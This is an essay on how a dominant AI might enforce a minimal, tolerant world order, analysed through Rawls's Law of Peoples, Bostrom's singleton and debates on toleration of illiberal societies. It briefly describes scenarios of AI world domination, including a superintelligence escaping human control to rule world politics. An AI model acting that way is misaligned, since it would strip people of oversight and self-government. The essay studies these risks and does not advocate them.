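# A tolerant minimal global order under a dominant AI, modeled on Rawls's Law of Peoples

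## What a minimal global order under a dominant AI would be

A minimal order is a global order that has few enforced rules and leaves each society's internal government mostly alone. Such an order could arise if a single AI system, or whoever directs it, became strong enough to impose any rules on the whole world but enforced only a short list, such as bans on aggression and on the gravest abuses. The enforcer is the dominant AI that applies these rules, regardless of who wrote them. The closest philosophical model is John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999), in which he asks how far liberal societies should tolerate nonliberal ones.

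Suppose that such an AI exists, and that a republic sends an armoured column across the border of a neighbouring theocracy. The AI shuts down the column's engines and radios within minutes, and the soldiers walk home. Under the theocracy's family law, a daughter inherits half of what her brother does, and a wife cannot divorce without her husband's consent. The people who built the AI think this law unjust, and the AI could overrule the family courts as easily as it stopped the column, but it does not interfere with them.

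Stopping the invasion seems easy to justify. Invasion kills people who had no say in it, and nearly every society has reason to want protection from it, whatever its religion or constitution, so the AI need not take a side on how people should live. Leaving the family law alone needs a different justification. Perhaps a society has a claim to run its own affairs, even badly. Perhaps outsiders misjudge what the law means to those who live under it, or a power that began by rewriting family law would not stop there. But the reason for stopping the invasion also counts against leaving the law alone, because the wife who cannot divorce had no say either, and the courts use force to keep her married. If the republic's generals announced that they were coming to free her, the AI would be protecting the courts from the only people offering to help. A defender of the order has to explain why force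 across a border matters so much more than force within a household, or else admit that the AI should also prevent some of what happens in households.

### How much power the enforcer would need

The AI in the example holds what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other powers large enough to make complete world domination possible. Later writers have tightened the term. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires an effective countermeasure against every move an opponent could make. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a definition under which the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers and keep that position indefinitely. Duration matters in practice because, as they point out, rivals who expect to catch up need to trust the leader's restraint only until then.

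Whether anyone could gain such an advantage is disputed, mainly because of nuclear weapons. A would-be dominant power would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and Patell and Guest think this would require meeting demanding technical conditions. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence stops even states with very powerful technology from imposing their political preferences on weaker ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) presents both sides. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and that even a superintelligence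 (an AI far more capable than any human) would struggle to overcome them.

If Fearon is right, the AI could safely stop the republic's tanks only if the republic had no nuclear weapons. The AI might still enforce a short list of rules, but the list would be short partly because the AI couldn't enforce more.

No AI system holds such power as of December 2026. The strongest public models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, cannot overrule a government. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* in November that AIs capable of overthrowing governments might or might not arrive within a year if trends continue. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts think superintelligent AI could come as soon as next year.

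### Bostrom's singleton

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might never use it. Using it could produce what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

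The concept of a singleton is much wider than world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also counts cases without any ruler. All advanced cultures might converge on the same values, or people might follow a moral code that requires them to favour fellow followers, until rejecting the code was no longer advantageous. All these singletons could solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's examples of such problems are arms races, a rush to colonise space that uses up the resources everyone hoped to share, a state or clique that uses a technological lead against the rest of humanity, and evolutionary pressures that push life toward dystopian forms.

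Two passages in Bostrom's note come close to describing a minimal order. He writes that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it aims at. A machine singleton might also be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only certain background conditions, such as security. Bostrom warns against picturing a singleton as a giant, rigid bureaucracy that keeps enlarging its own powers, since only some singletons would have those traits. He shows that a restrained singleton is a coherent idea, but he doesn't estimate how likely restraint is. LessWrong's wiki entry *Singleton* adds that a singleton could end arms races, but that any singleton, including a nearly invisible one, would take away the choice between ruling systems.

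Bostrom's main worry is that a singleton might go bad. When a single state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, rivals overtake it and may invade, some of its people emigrate, foreign technology spreads into it, and reformers can cite more successful societies as examples. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures because there would be no societies outside it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within itself to reduce this risk.

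Even when a minimal order works exactly as intended, its ban on aggression deliberately removes one corrective on the same list, invasion. The theocracy no longer has to fear that a stronger neighbour will exploit its weaknesses, so its rulers lose one of the oldest reasons to reform. Emigration, trade and the example of other countries remain as correctives only if the rules leave room for them. A theocracy with sealed borders and a censored network, protected from invasion by the enforcer, would be better insulated from change than almost any state in history. An order with few rules can therefore still have a large effect on the societies under it, depending on what the rules protect.

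Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life would eventually form a singleton. He extrapolated from the progression from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and added that surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could help a singleton form, while cryptography could hinder one that relied on strong central control. The historical trend is weak support for a single top authority. The two most ambitious attempts he named, the League of Nations and the United Nations, both followed world wars, and neither could overrule a great power. His claim that a singleton with good enough security technology might be stable forever is more troubling.

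### When leaving a society alone counts as toleration

An enforcer that leaves the theocracy's courts alone is not necessarily tolerating them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, an agent tolerates something when it judges the thing negatively, could suppress it, and deliberately refrains. Cohen (2004), in *What Toleration Is*, argues that the agent must also refrain on principle. People who hold back because they think they must, rather than because they think they should, are only enduring the thing.

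Tolerating something requires objecting to it; otherwise one is merely indifferent. In Cohen's example, a man who walks past a baseball game that doesn't interest him isn't tolerating it, though he might tolerate someone throwing a ball against his own wall. An AI whose goals had nothing to do with inheritance law would be similarly indifferent, and would leave the courts alone only until they got in the way of something it did pursue.

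Toleration also differs from approval, since people don't tolerate what they promote. Bostrom mentions that a machine singleton might increase the diversity within it because diversity served its goals. Such an enforcer would preserve the theocracy for the diversity it adds, and might object to reform from within.

In the remaining case, the AI leaves a society alone because it is unable to interfere, which is not toleration. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Epictetus, who grew up a slave and taught forbearance, but a slave cannot tolerate a master he has no power to resist. The emperor Marcus Aurelius had the power to tolerate Christians but continued to persecute them. An AI that spares the theocracy for fear of its missiles is closer to the slave, and may behave differently once the missiles no longer work.

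Philosophers disagree over how real an agent's power to interfere must be for it to count as tolerant. For Cohen, it is enough that the agent believes it could interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* allows that even a powerless minority can be tolerant if it would not suppress others given the chance. The dispute hardly matters for the enforcer, which clearly has the power, but it matters for everyone else. Once the AI has stopped the tanks, the republic's citizens know they can't impose their family law on the theocracy next door. On Cohen's account, they no longer tolerate the theocracy, at least where force is concerned, and merely put up with it. On the encyclopedia's account, they may still be tolerant, depending on what they would do if the AI vanished. An order could therefore keep the peace for a century without its member societies learning to tolerate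 one another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the limits of toleration. Besides reasons for objecting to a practice and reasons for accepting it, there are reasons for rejecting it, which at some point outweigh the reasons for accepting it. This creates two boundaries, one between what the tolerator agrees with and what it thinks wrong but tolerable, and another between the tolerable and the intolerable. In the example, the family law falls between the two boundaries and the invasion falls beyond both. The concept of toleration doesn't determine where either boundary should lie. That depends on a further moral or political view, and a dominant party's view may be partial. The entry notes that the label "intolerant", which puts a group outside the limits, has often been applied one-sidedly.

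It also matters whether the parties to toleration are equals. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 settled terms among groups of roughly equal strength, each of which had something to lose from more fighting. In the Edict of Nantes of 1598, an authority granted toleration to a minority on the authority's conditions, and the minority had to accept its inferior place. The encyclopedia calls this second kind the permission conception, and quotes Goethe's complaint that to tolerate is to insult. Under a dominant AI, both the theocracy and the republic would be in the minority's position.

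### Three arrangements that look alike

It is hard to say whether an AI can object to anything, but the order may not depend on the answer. If the enforcer only applies a list, then those who wrote the list had already done the objecting and the holding back. Who they were depends on which of three arrangements is in force. These are easy to confuse because they look the same from inside the theocracy as long as the border is secure and the courts are working.

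An AI might rule on its own judgment. Bostrom's friendly machine is the hopeful version. Rendall and colleagues describe the dangerous one, in which a superintelligence escapes human control and becomes the "hierarch" of world politics, perhaps at the cost of human survival. Either way, the theocracy's position depends on the AI's actual values, and the theocracy has no government to petition if the AI changes course.

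One state might direct the AI. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with a decisive advantage could take international relations from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. Patell and Guest ask how the United States, if it gained such an advantage, could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use the advantage to threaten their survival. Promises would do little to convince them, because today's penalties for breaking promises may seem trivial compared with the gains from domination, and because leaders and their aims change. Sacrifices meant to show restraint are little better if the state bears the same loss whatever it does later. An aggressive state would make them too, since it has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war while it prepares.

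Patell and Guest are more hopeful where adversaries are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States is on track to get one. That reason for hope applies only before anyone dominates. Under an established minimal order, other states would already know that the advantage was real and would be unsure only about intentions.

"One state" may also overstate how many people are in charge. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Torges acknowledges that the figure rests largely on gut estimates.

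Several states might instead agree on rules and build them into the AI. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose agents that carry out their state's instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. If the treaty forbids aggression, a state's own AI would refuse to plan an invasion, so no one would have to stop its army at the border. The proposal fits a dominant AI only in part, because it assumes many agents working for many states that can bargain and check one another's compliance. Even in that setting, Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that monitoring could expose secrets and that agents might exploit loopholes. If a single AI enforcer were stronger than all the states together, they could still write the treaty, but they could do little if the AI departed from it.

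The arrangements can also overlap. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. An AI trained on such a text might act like one that follows a treaty. But a single country could delete the passage, and other governments might find it very hard to verify that it hadn't already done so or didn't have a second, secret system. To tell which arrangement is in force, one can ask who could change the rule about the theocracy without anyone else's consent.

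### Three questions

A minimal global order has to specify what the dominant AI enforces. Proposals for an AI that only keeps the peace would have it stop an invasion but not help a woman in a theocracy who wants to leave her marriage or the country. A longer list of rules might guarantee her a way out of either, but each added guarantee would leave the theocracy less freedom to make its own laws.

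The restraint might not last. An enforcer that could rewrite family law at any time would have to keep choosing not to, through successive leaders or versions of its software, while some people in every generation urged it to act.

The AI, the state that owns it, or the parties to a treaty might set the limits, and the people running the first project to build human-level AI might decide who does before anyone else has a say. A theocracy and a republic would both have to live within limits that neither could enforce or resist, and it is unclear whether either would still be self-governing.

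## Rawls's Law of Peoples

Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, gives a detailed answer to why borders should matter so much. He extends the principles of justice he had already worked out for a single liberal democracy to the foreign policy of such a democracy, then checks whether some societies that are not liberal could accept the same principles (p. 10). His law of peoples is a set of moral standards for judging international law, not a legal code. He had sketched the theory in an essay of the same title (1993), but was never satisfied with that essay (p. v).

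### Why peoples, and not states or persons

A liberal people controls its government, which serves the people's basic interests. Its members share what John Stuart Mill called common sympathies, whatever their source. It also has a moral character, meaning it offers other peoples fair terms and keeps to them if the others do (pp. 23–25).

States, as theorists of international politics usually describe them, lack this moral character. They pursue power, prestige and wealth. Traditional international law let them go to war for reasons of policy and treat the people inside their borders as they liked. Rawls denies peoples both powers (pp. 25–29). An actor that breaks any agreement whenever it benefits from doing so cannot be a party to a fair one, so he builds the theory for actors that would keep their word.

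Real governments do not fully fit Rawls's idea of a people. A democracy may behave like a people toward its equals and like a state toward a weak country. Rawls mentions the American operations that overturned elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran, and blames them on the shortcomings of actual democracies (p. 53).

Charles Beitz, Thomas Pogge and other philosophers had instead proposed a single imagined agreement among all the individuals in the world. Such an agreement would presumably give everyone equal basic liberties. Rawls objects that it would decide the question of toleration before anyone had examined it, because every nonliberal society would then be a proper target for pressure (pp. 60, 82–83). He was milder in the 1993 essay. There he thought a global agreement might well produce the same principles, but that treating everyone as a free and equal individual made its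 basis too narrow.

This objection also applies if the parties are peoples. That choice decides something in advance too, because the wife in the theocracy who cannot divorce has no representative of her own.

### The two international agreements

The original position is Rawls's thought experiment about fair agreement. Representatives choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance, which hides the facts that would tempt them to favor their own side. If the set-up is fair, the principles they would choose are a good guide to what fair terms are. In the domestic version, they represent the citizens of one liberal society.

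For the international version, Rawls begins with liberal peoples only. Their representatives know that they speak for liberal democracies, but they do not know the size of their people's territory or population, its strength relative to others, its natural resources or its level of economic development (pp. 32–33). Someone who might turn out to speak for either Luxembourg or the United States has little reason to favour a rule that lets the strong do as they please. Nor would any representative agree to maximise total welfare across the world, since no people will treat another's gains as outweighing its own losses (p. 40). They settle on eight principles (p. 37), in paraphrase:

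1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples must respect this.
2. Peoples keep their treaties and other undertakings.
3. Peoples are equals, and are parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. Peoples do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. Peoples may defend themselves, but may not start a war for any other reason.
6. Peoples honour human rights.
7. Peoples observe limits on how they fight.
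8. Peoples help others whose unfavourable conditions prevent them from having a just or decent regime.

The last of these principles is new to the book. Rawls's 1993 essay listed only seven and discussed help for poorer societies separately. He regards even the longer list as incomplete. The representatives would add standards of fair trade, a cooperative bank, and a Confederation of Peoples resembling an idealised United Nations (pp. 42–43). Nonintervention would need exceptions for outlaw states and grave violations of human rights (p. 37).

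The representatives have less to choose between than in the domestic original position, where they compare rival theories of justice. Here Rawls takes the principles from the history of international law, and the representatives debate only how to interpret them (pp. 40–42). He does consider one alternative, the old right of states to go to war for their own interests, and argues that liberal peoples would reject it. The argument shows that familiar principles could pass a fair test, but it gives much less reason to think the representatives would prefer them to other lists, because Rawls considers hardly any others.

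Rawls then repeats the exercise with representatives of decent peoples, who are not liberal but meet certain moral conditions. These peoples don't wage aggressive war, so their representatives can accept an equal footing with others. They want security, independence, trade, help in hard times and protection for their members' human rights, and they adopt the same eight principles (p. 69).

Rawls argues that a society can rank its own members and still reasonably demand equality with other societies. Similarly, a government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals on a question of policy, although only the Catholic Church is organised hierarchically (p. 69).

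Liberal peoples first agree on the eight principles among themselves, and decent nonliberal peoples then agree to the same principles separately, without any bargaining between the two groups. The second agreement is meant to assure liberals that their foreign policy is also reasonable from a decent nonliberal point of view (pp. 10, 58). People drafting rules for an AI enforcer could run a similar check by asking whether a government with very different values could accept each rule. But they would be relying on their own judgment, and a rule could pass the check without any actual theocracy having agreed to it.

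### Five kinds of society

Rawls sorts societies into five kinds (pp. 4–5, 63, 90, 92). He calls liberal and decent peoples "well-ordered", and those that follow the eight principles in dealing with one another make up the Society of Peoples.

| Kind of society | What marks it | How well-ordered peoples should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal people | A constitutional democracy with equal basic liberties | As an equal member of the Society of Peoples |
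| Decent people | Not liberal, but passes the tests of decency | As an equal member, without sanctions to make it liberal |
| Outlaw state | Refuses to comply with a reasonable Law of Peoples, through aggression or violations of human rights | With criticism, exclusion and sanctions, and with force in self-defence or in grave cases |
| Burdened society | Not aggressive, but lacks the political culture, skills or resources to become well-ordered | With assistance until it can support just or decent institutions |
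| Benevolent absolutism | Honours human rights but gives its members no meaningful role in political decisions | As a society with a right to defend itself, but not as a well-ordered people |

For Rawls, a liberal people that tolerates a decent one must not only leave it alone but also recognise it as an equal and offer it reasons that both can share (p. 59). He thinks that refusing this respect would cause bitterness and might slow reform (pp. 61–62), though his critics doubt that this justifies leaving people without equal rights. An enforcer that merely left the theocracy alone would treat it as Rawls treats a benevolent absolutism, which has a claim not to be attacked but is not recognised as an equal.

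Benevolent absolutisms do not appear in the 1993 essay, and their position in the book is a little unclear. Rawls writes that these societies honour human rights (p. 4), but later that they honour most of them (p. 63). His rules protect them from forceful intervention if they honour all human rights, but if they honour only most, whether the rules protect them depends on which rights they violate.

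### The tests of decency

The tests that a decent people must pass are demanding (pp. 64–72):

- **No aggressive aims.** The society pursues its legitimate ends through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means. If its religion seeks influence abroad, it does so in ways that respect the independence and liberties of other societies.
- **Human rights.** Its legal system secures them for every member.
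- **Duties under law.** The law places genuine moral duties on everyone in the territory. People can see these duties as fitting a shared idea of justice, and do not obey only because they fear force.
- **A sincere idea of the common good.** Judges and other officials believe, sincerely and not unreasonably, that the law follows an idea of justice that takes account of everyone's fundamental interests as the society understands them. They must be willing to defend the law publicly on those terms.
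- **A consultation hierarchy.** Representative bodies speak for the groups that make up the society, and the government must hear them.

In a consultation hierarchy, people take part in politics as members of associations or estates, not as individual voters. Rawls defends this arrangement with an argument from Hegel, who thought that individual voting encourages citizens to put their private economic interests ahead of the community's (p. 73). Members can object at some stage of the process, often when their group selects its representatives. Officials must then give a conscientious reply, and may not dismiss the objectors as too ignorant to understand. Objectors who find the reply inadequate may explain why and ask again (p. 72), but they cannot outvote the rulers.

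A decent people may have a state religion, but it may not persecute other faiths, and it must allow dissenters to emigrate and help them do so (p. 74). Rawls does not require any other country to admit them. He compares the right to emigrate to the right to marry, which a person can exercise only with a willing partner. The right to emigrate therefore falls short of an exit right, which is an enforceable freedom to leave one society and be received by another.

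Rawls sets out these tests without deriving them from a definition of decency, and leaves readers to judge whether a society that passes them deserves acceptance. He guesses that most reasonable citizens of liberal societies would say it does (p. 67). He had become slightly less generous about the religious doctrines involved since 1993, when he called them "not unreasonable". In the book he calls them only "not fully unreasonable" (p. 74).

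### Kazanistan

Rawls invents a Muslim country, Kazanistan, to show that a society could pass the tests without being liberal (pp. 75–78). Kazanistan does not separate church and state. Islam is the favoured religion, and only Muslims may hold the higher political and judicial offices. Members of other religions practise without fear, run their own cultural associations, and can rise to senior command in the armed forces. Kazanistan's rulers do not seek an empire, partly because its theologians understand jihad as a spiritual and moral struggle.

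Every person in Kazanistan belongs to a group represented by a body that includes some of its members. The rulers weigh what each body says, then make the final decision according to the country's special priorities, one of which is to be a Muslim people that respects its religious minorities. Representatives can object in assemblies, and the government has to answer them. Rawls imagines that such dissent has already led to important reforms in the rights and role of women, after judges agreed that the existing norms did not fit the society's own idea of the common good.

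Kazanistan lacks several equal liberties. Liberty of conscience exists but is not equal, because the state favours one faith. Political liberty is also unequal, because Kazanistan does not follow the principle of one person, one vote and closes the highest offices to part of the population. A Christian, for example, cannot become a senior judge, however able. Rawls concedes that Kazanistan is not perfectly just, but thinks something like it is the best we can realistically hope for (p. 78).

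Rawls claims only that a decent society is conceivable and would deserve toleration. In *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, Förster (2012) identified Oman, Qatar and Singapore as real examples. She also asked whether decent societies keep the peace, as established democracies tend to do with one another. She found the idea well grounded in theory but the evidence, from only three countries, rather weak.

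Whether the theocracy from the earlier example would count as decent depends less on its family law than on what a woman can do to challenge it. If a council with a majority of women could contest the divorce rule, and the judges had to give a serious answer, the theocracy might resemble Kazanistan before its reforms. It would not count as decent if the police arrested the woman for complaining.

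### Human rights as a limit on sovereignty

Rawls's list of human rights is short (p. 65). It includes a right to life, which covers subsistence and security, and a right to liberty, which covers freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, and enough freedom of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought. It also includes personal property and formal equality, meaning that the law treats similar cases similarly. Later he mentions the security of ethnic groups from mass murder and genocide (p. 79). The list does not include a right to vote or a general right to free speech.

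In the 1993 version, Rawls counted freedom of association and the right to emigrate as human rights. In the book, he dropped freedom of association from the list and made the right to emigrate one of the conditions a decent hierarchical society must meet.

A footnote in the book makes it less clear which rights are on the list. Rawls writes that Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 may all count as human rights proper, "pending certain questions of interpretation" (p. 80). He sets aside Article 1, on the freedom and equality of all human beings, as a statement of liberal aspirations, and he thinks the rights to social security and equal pay presuppose particular institutions.

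Article 16, which falls inside Rawls's range, gives men and women equal rights in marriage and divorce. Taken at face value, the footnote would make the theocracy's divorce law a violation of human rights. Under the list in the main text, the law would not be a violation, because a court that refuses a divorce to every wife who lacks her husband's consent is treating similar cases similarly. An enforcer that followed Rawls would need to know which list to apply, because the choice would determine whether much of the theocracy's family law violates human rights.

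Rawls defends these rights by arguing that a society which regularly violates them has no system of social cooperation, only command by force (p. 68). He does not base them on human dignity or God's law, because many decent peoples might reject such a foundation as foreign to them. The rights have three roles in the theory. A society must honour them to count as decent. If it does honour them, outsiders cannot justifiably impose sanctions or use military force against it. The rights also limit how far peoples may differ from one another (p. 80). Sovereignty therefore gives a government much less freedom at home than governments have traditionally claimed.

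### When outsiders may intervene

Well-ordered peoples may fight to defend themselves or their allies and, in grave cases, to protect human rights. They would normally respond to an outlaw state with public criticism first, then refuse it economic help and exclude it from cooperative arrangements (p. 93). Rawls treats the choice among these measures as a matter of political judgment.

Rawls considers a developed society resembling the Aztecs, which threatens no law-abiding neighbour but enslaves its lower class and sacrifices some of its younger slaves in temples (pp. 93–94). He thinks outsiders should first try to persuade it that it cannot join a system of cooperation while it does this, but may intervene by force if the offences are egregious and sanctions fail. Elsewhere he defends coercing outlaw states partly on the ground that they endanger everyone (p. 81). That reason does not apply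 to a society that threatens no one outside it, so the victims' rights alone must justify the intervention. An AI that enforced only a rule against aggression would have no ground to intervene in this case.

Rawls, by contrast, is very restrained about decent peoples. Liberal citizens may criticise Kazanistan freely and raise private money to encourage liberal reforms there, but their government should not impose sanctions or even offer subsidies as an incentive to become more liberal (pp. 84–85). A decent people that wants to reform may ask for a loan on ordinary terms. If the enforcer followed this advice, it could not pay the theocracy to change its divorce law, provided the theocracy was decent.

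### Where the duty of assistance stops

Burdened societies have a claim to help, but Rawls does not think money alone will give them what they lack. He conjectures that a people's wealth depends mainly on its political culture, its institutions and the industriousness of its members, and that almost any society could become well-ordered with the resources it has (p. 108). His examples are Japan, which has done well with few resources, and Argentina, which has had serious difficulties despite having many. He also cites Amartya Sen's research on four famines, in which government failure mattered more than any shortage of food (p. 109). Rawls allows donors to attach conditions that protect women's human rights (pp. 110–111), but not to use force to change a burdened society's culture.

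The duty of assistance ends when the society can manage its own affairs under just or decent institutions, even if it is still relatively poor (p. 111). Rawls imagines two countries that start with the same wealth and population. One industrialises and saves more, while the other prefers a slower, more pastoral life, and some decades later the industrial country is twice as rich. If both are liberal or decent and chose freely, he sees no reason to tax the richer one to benefit the other (p. 117). Beitz and Pogge had defended principles of global redistribution, and Rawls objects to any version that has no end point.

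His example works because the two countries differ only in what they chose. If trade rules or past conquest explained much of the gap in wealth between real countries, it would be harder to defend ending assistance once a people has decent institutions. Comparing Japan with Argentina cannot rule out that possibility. Rawls partly allows for this worry, since he says peoples must correct any unjustified effects that cooperative organisations have on the distribution of wealth (p. 115).

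### What an AI enforcer would change

Rawls wrote for a world of many peoples, none of which rules the others. A people keeps fair terms when it has assurance that others will keep them too (p. 25). He accepts that one strong expansionist state would be enough to keep the cycle of war going, and he expects the other peoples to build institutions to constrain it (p. 48). A state that directed a dominant AI would need no assurance from others, and no coalition could constrain it. Its leaders could still use the veil of ignorance to work out what fair terms would look like, but outside the thought experiment they would know exactly how strong they were.

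Rawls also relies on peoples needing one another, though he does not list this as an assumption. In his account, trade benefits everyone provided the wealthier nations do not try to monopolise the market (pp. 42–43). Excluding an outlaw state puts pressure on it only if it wants what the others have. Even concern for foreigners begins in self-interest, because well-ordered neighbours are safer, and it deepens as peoples work together over a long period (pp. 112–113). The republic and the theocracy might still trade under an AI enforcer and come to care about each other in this way. But the enforcer, or the state behind it, might need nothing from either of them, and then self-interest would not lead it to care about them.

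Finally, Rawls places no authority above peoples. He rejects a world state because he expects it to become either a despotism or a fragile empire (p. 36), and his Confederation condemns abuses or authorises force on behalf of its members. An AI that could stop any army would be an authority above all peoples, even if it applied his eight principles exactly. The principle that peoples are parties to the agreements that bind them would at least require their consent to the AI's rules. But all eight principles concern how peoples treat one another, and they provide no remedy if an enforcer that is not a people breaks the rules.

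## Reasons to tolerate illiberal societies when intervention is cheap

Governments that object to a neighbour's laws usually don't intervene, because invading would be worse. Soldiers and civilians would die, the occupation might fail, and other states might join the war. An enforcer that could remove a government overnight without hurting anyone would face none of these problems. If they were the only reasons for restraint, it would have no reason to leave a theocracy's family law in place.

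Rawls offers a reason that has nothing to do with the price of war. His argument for tolerating decent peoples runs roughly as follows (pp. 59–62):

1. A liberal society tolerates its citizens' religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, including illiberal ones, provided those doctrines are compatible with a just constitution.
2. Peoples stand to one another in international society much as citizens do within a liberal society.
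3. Decent peoples are reasonable enough to live with others on fair terms, since they honour human rights and follow the eight principles.
4. Liberal peoples therefore owe decent peoples equal standing, and may not use sanctions to make them liberal.

If the argument works, it works however cheap intervention becomes. But critics have attacked all three premises.

### What liberal states tolerate at home

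The first premise is true but covers less than Rawls needs. A liberal state lets the Catholic Church refuse to ordain women, but it would not let the Church bar women from the supreme court or send police to keep them in their marriages. Kok-Chor Tan (2005) argues in *International Toleration* that the analogy fails here. At home, Rawls tolerates illiberal views about religion and morality but not illiberal ways of running the state, and he calls a doctrine unreasonable if it cannot support a democratic society. Abroad, he tolerates whole political systems, including that of Kazanistan, which, unlike a church, has its own courts and army.

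Leaving Kazanistan is also much harder than leaving the Catholic Church, because someone who leaves Kazanistan gives up her country with no guarantee that another will admit her, while a former Catholic keeps her citizenship and legal rights. Tan (1998), in *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, had already traced the problem to Rawls's idea of toleration itself rather than to a mistake in applying it abroad.

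Some defenders of Rawls reply that the analogy concerns whom we owe reasons to. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, by Pietro Maffettone, credits this reply to Thomas Porter. On this view, liberals owe a justification to nonliberals who are willing to comply with liberal principles of justice for the right reasons, and decent peoples willingly comply with the principles that govern relations between peoples. This explains why the republic owes Kazanistan's government an argument and not an ultimatum. It is a weaker answer to a Christian lawyer in Kazanistan who can never become a senior judge, because he also keeps to fair terms, and the only justification his government gives him starts from a religion he doesn't share.

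### Whether a people is like a person

Cosmopolitans reject the second premise because they hold that individual persons, not nations or peoples, are the ultimate units of moral concern. Tan favours the single global agreement among individuals that Rawls rejected, and expects it to guarantee everyone the freedom to choose and revise a way of life. Rawls complains that such an agreement decides the question of toleration in advance. Tan and Beitz reply that Rawls does this himself when he starts by assuming that decent societies should be tolerated, because a theory of justice is supposed to discover the limits of toleration.

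In *Being Liberal Abroad*, Jenkins (2005) answers that Rawls never values peoples apart from their members, because a society counts as decent only if it secures its members' human rights and gives them some political voice. She adds that a thought experiment about free and equal individuals is not neutral either, because it models how citizens of democracies see themselves. Someone could base a similar thought experiment on an interpretation of the Koran and use it to justify coercing liberal states.

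Jenkins is right that both starting points assume something, but people lose different things under each. If everyone gets liberal rights, a contented woman in Kazanistan loses a Muslim state she values, though she can still live as a devout Muslim and defer to her elders. If only peoples are parties to the agreement, the Christian lawyer loses his career and has no say in the matter.

Wu, in *Rawlsian Toleration among Peoples and Its Critics*, defends the second premise with the example of nuclear weapons. Plainly, not every individual on Earth should have an equal right to own them, so some rules have to apply to nations. But a rule that applies to nations can still exist for the sake of the people in them.

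Maffettone gives the premise a firmer basis. A group can have a right to govern itself because self-government is good for its members, which does not require thinking of a people as a large person. Rawls's theory of domestic justice hardly mentions citizens' interest in self-government, but it assumes a closed society, where they can take self-government for granted.

This helps answer another objection, that liberal peoples drawing up the first international agreement among themselves would have no reason to settle for a short list of human rights when they all guarantee much longer lists at home. Maffettone replies that they would gain little by duplicating those guarantees and would lose control over them. Suppose they all accept Rawls's rule that economic inequalities must benefit the worst-off, and write it into international law. The citizens of one country could not later vote to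 drop it. Even with basic liberties, a country that suffers repeated terrorist attacks may want to restrict speech that supports the terrorists, and Maffettone would leave that decision to its public.

An AI enforcer would make this worry more serious, because a country could not quietly ignore it the way it can ignore a treaty. But both examples concern countries whose citizens vote as equals. In Kazanistan, the people whom the law excludes from office had no equal say in it, so the appeal to self-government is weaker there. Maffettone accepts that self-determination has to be balanced against individual rights, and doesn't claim to have found the right balance.

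### Whether decent societies oppress their members

Rawls's own work offers an argument against the third premise. He wrote that a democratic society could keep all its citizens committed to a single religious or philosophical doctrine only by using state power oppressively. Kazanistan bases its law on one religion and has minorities and dissenters, so by his reasoning it seems to oppress them.

Maffettone replies that all states coerce people, and that calling some of this coercion oppressive requires a standard for how states should use their power. The critics use a liberal standard, which assumes that every society should be liberal. He also suggests that people who grow up under decent institutions may disagree less deeply than those who grow up under free ones, so a government could keep them united with less force.

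The critics do need to argue for their standard, but they can, for instance by saying that the lawyer's exclusion harms him for a belief that harms nobody. The suggestion about shallower disagreement is harder to assess, because the institutions may have produced the agreement. Tan says that a society may lack visible dissent because it has indoctrinated its members. He also imagines a society in which women may question their subordination only through male heads of household or religious leaders. The people with authority over them would then decide how much of their objection anyone else heard.

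These objections seriously weaken Rawls's argument as a defence of equal standing, but they do not yet show that anyone may intervene. Tan separates judging a society from forcing it to change. He would deny decent societies full moral standing, criticise them openly and offer them trade incentives, much as the European Union requires democratic reforms from countries that want to join. Force would also have to meet the traditional conditions for a just war, including proper authority, last resort, a reasonable chance of success and proportionality (the good achieved must justify the harm). He expects few wars for liberal rights to meet these conditions.

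But proportionality and the chance of success depend largely on how much harm force does and whether it works. A bloodless intervention by an overwhelmingly strong AI would meet both conditions far more easily than any war. Proper authority and last resort would still matter, but Tan's position would protect Kazanistan much less than it does in a world of ordinary armies.

### Which reasons depend on cost

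| Reason not to intervene | If the enforcer could remove a government without bloodshed |
|---|---|
| Soldiers and civilians would die | Disappears |
| Other states might join the war | Disappears, unless one of them could still retaliate |
| Freedom installed by outsiders would not last | Weakens, because the enforcer could guard the new constitution |
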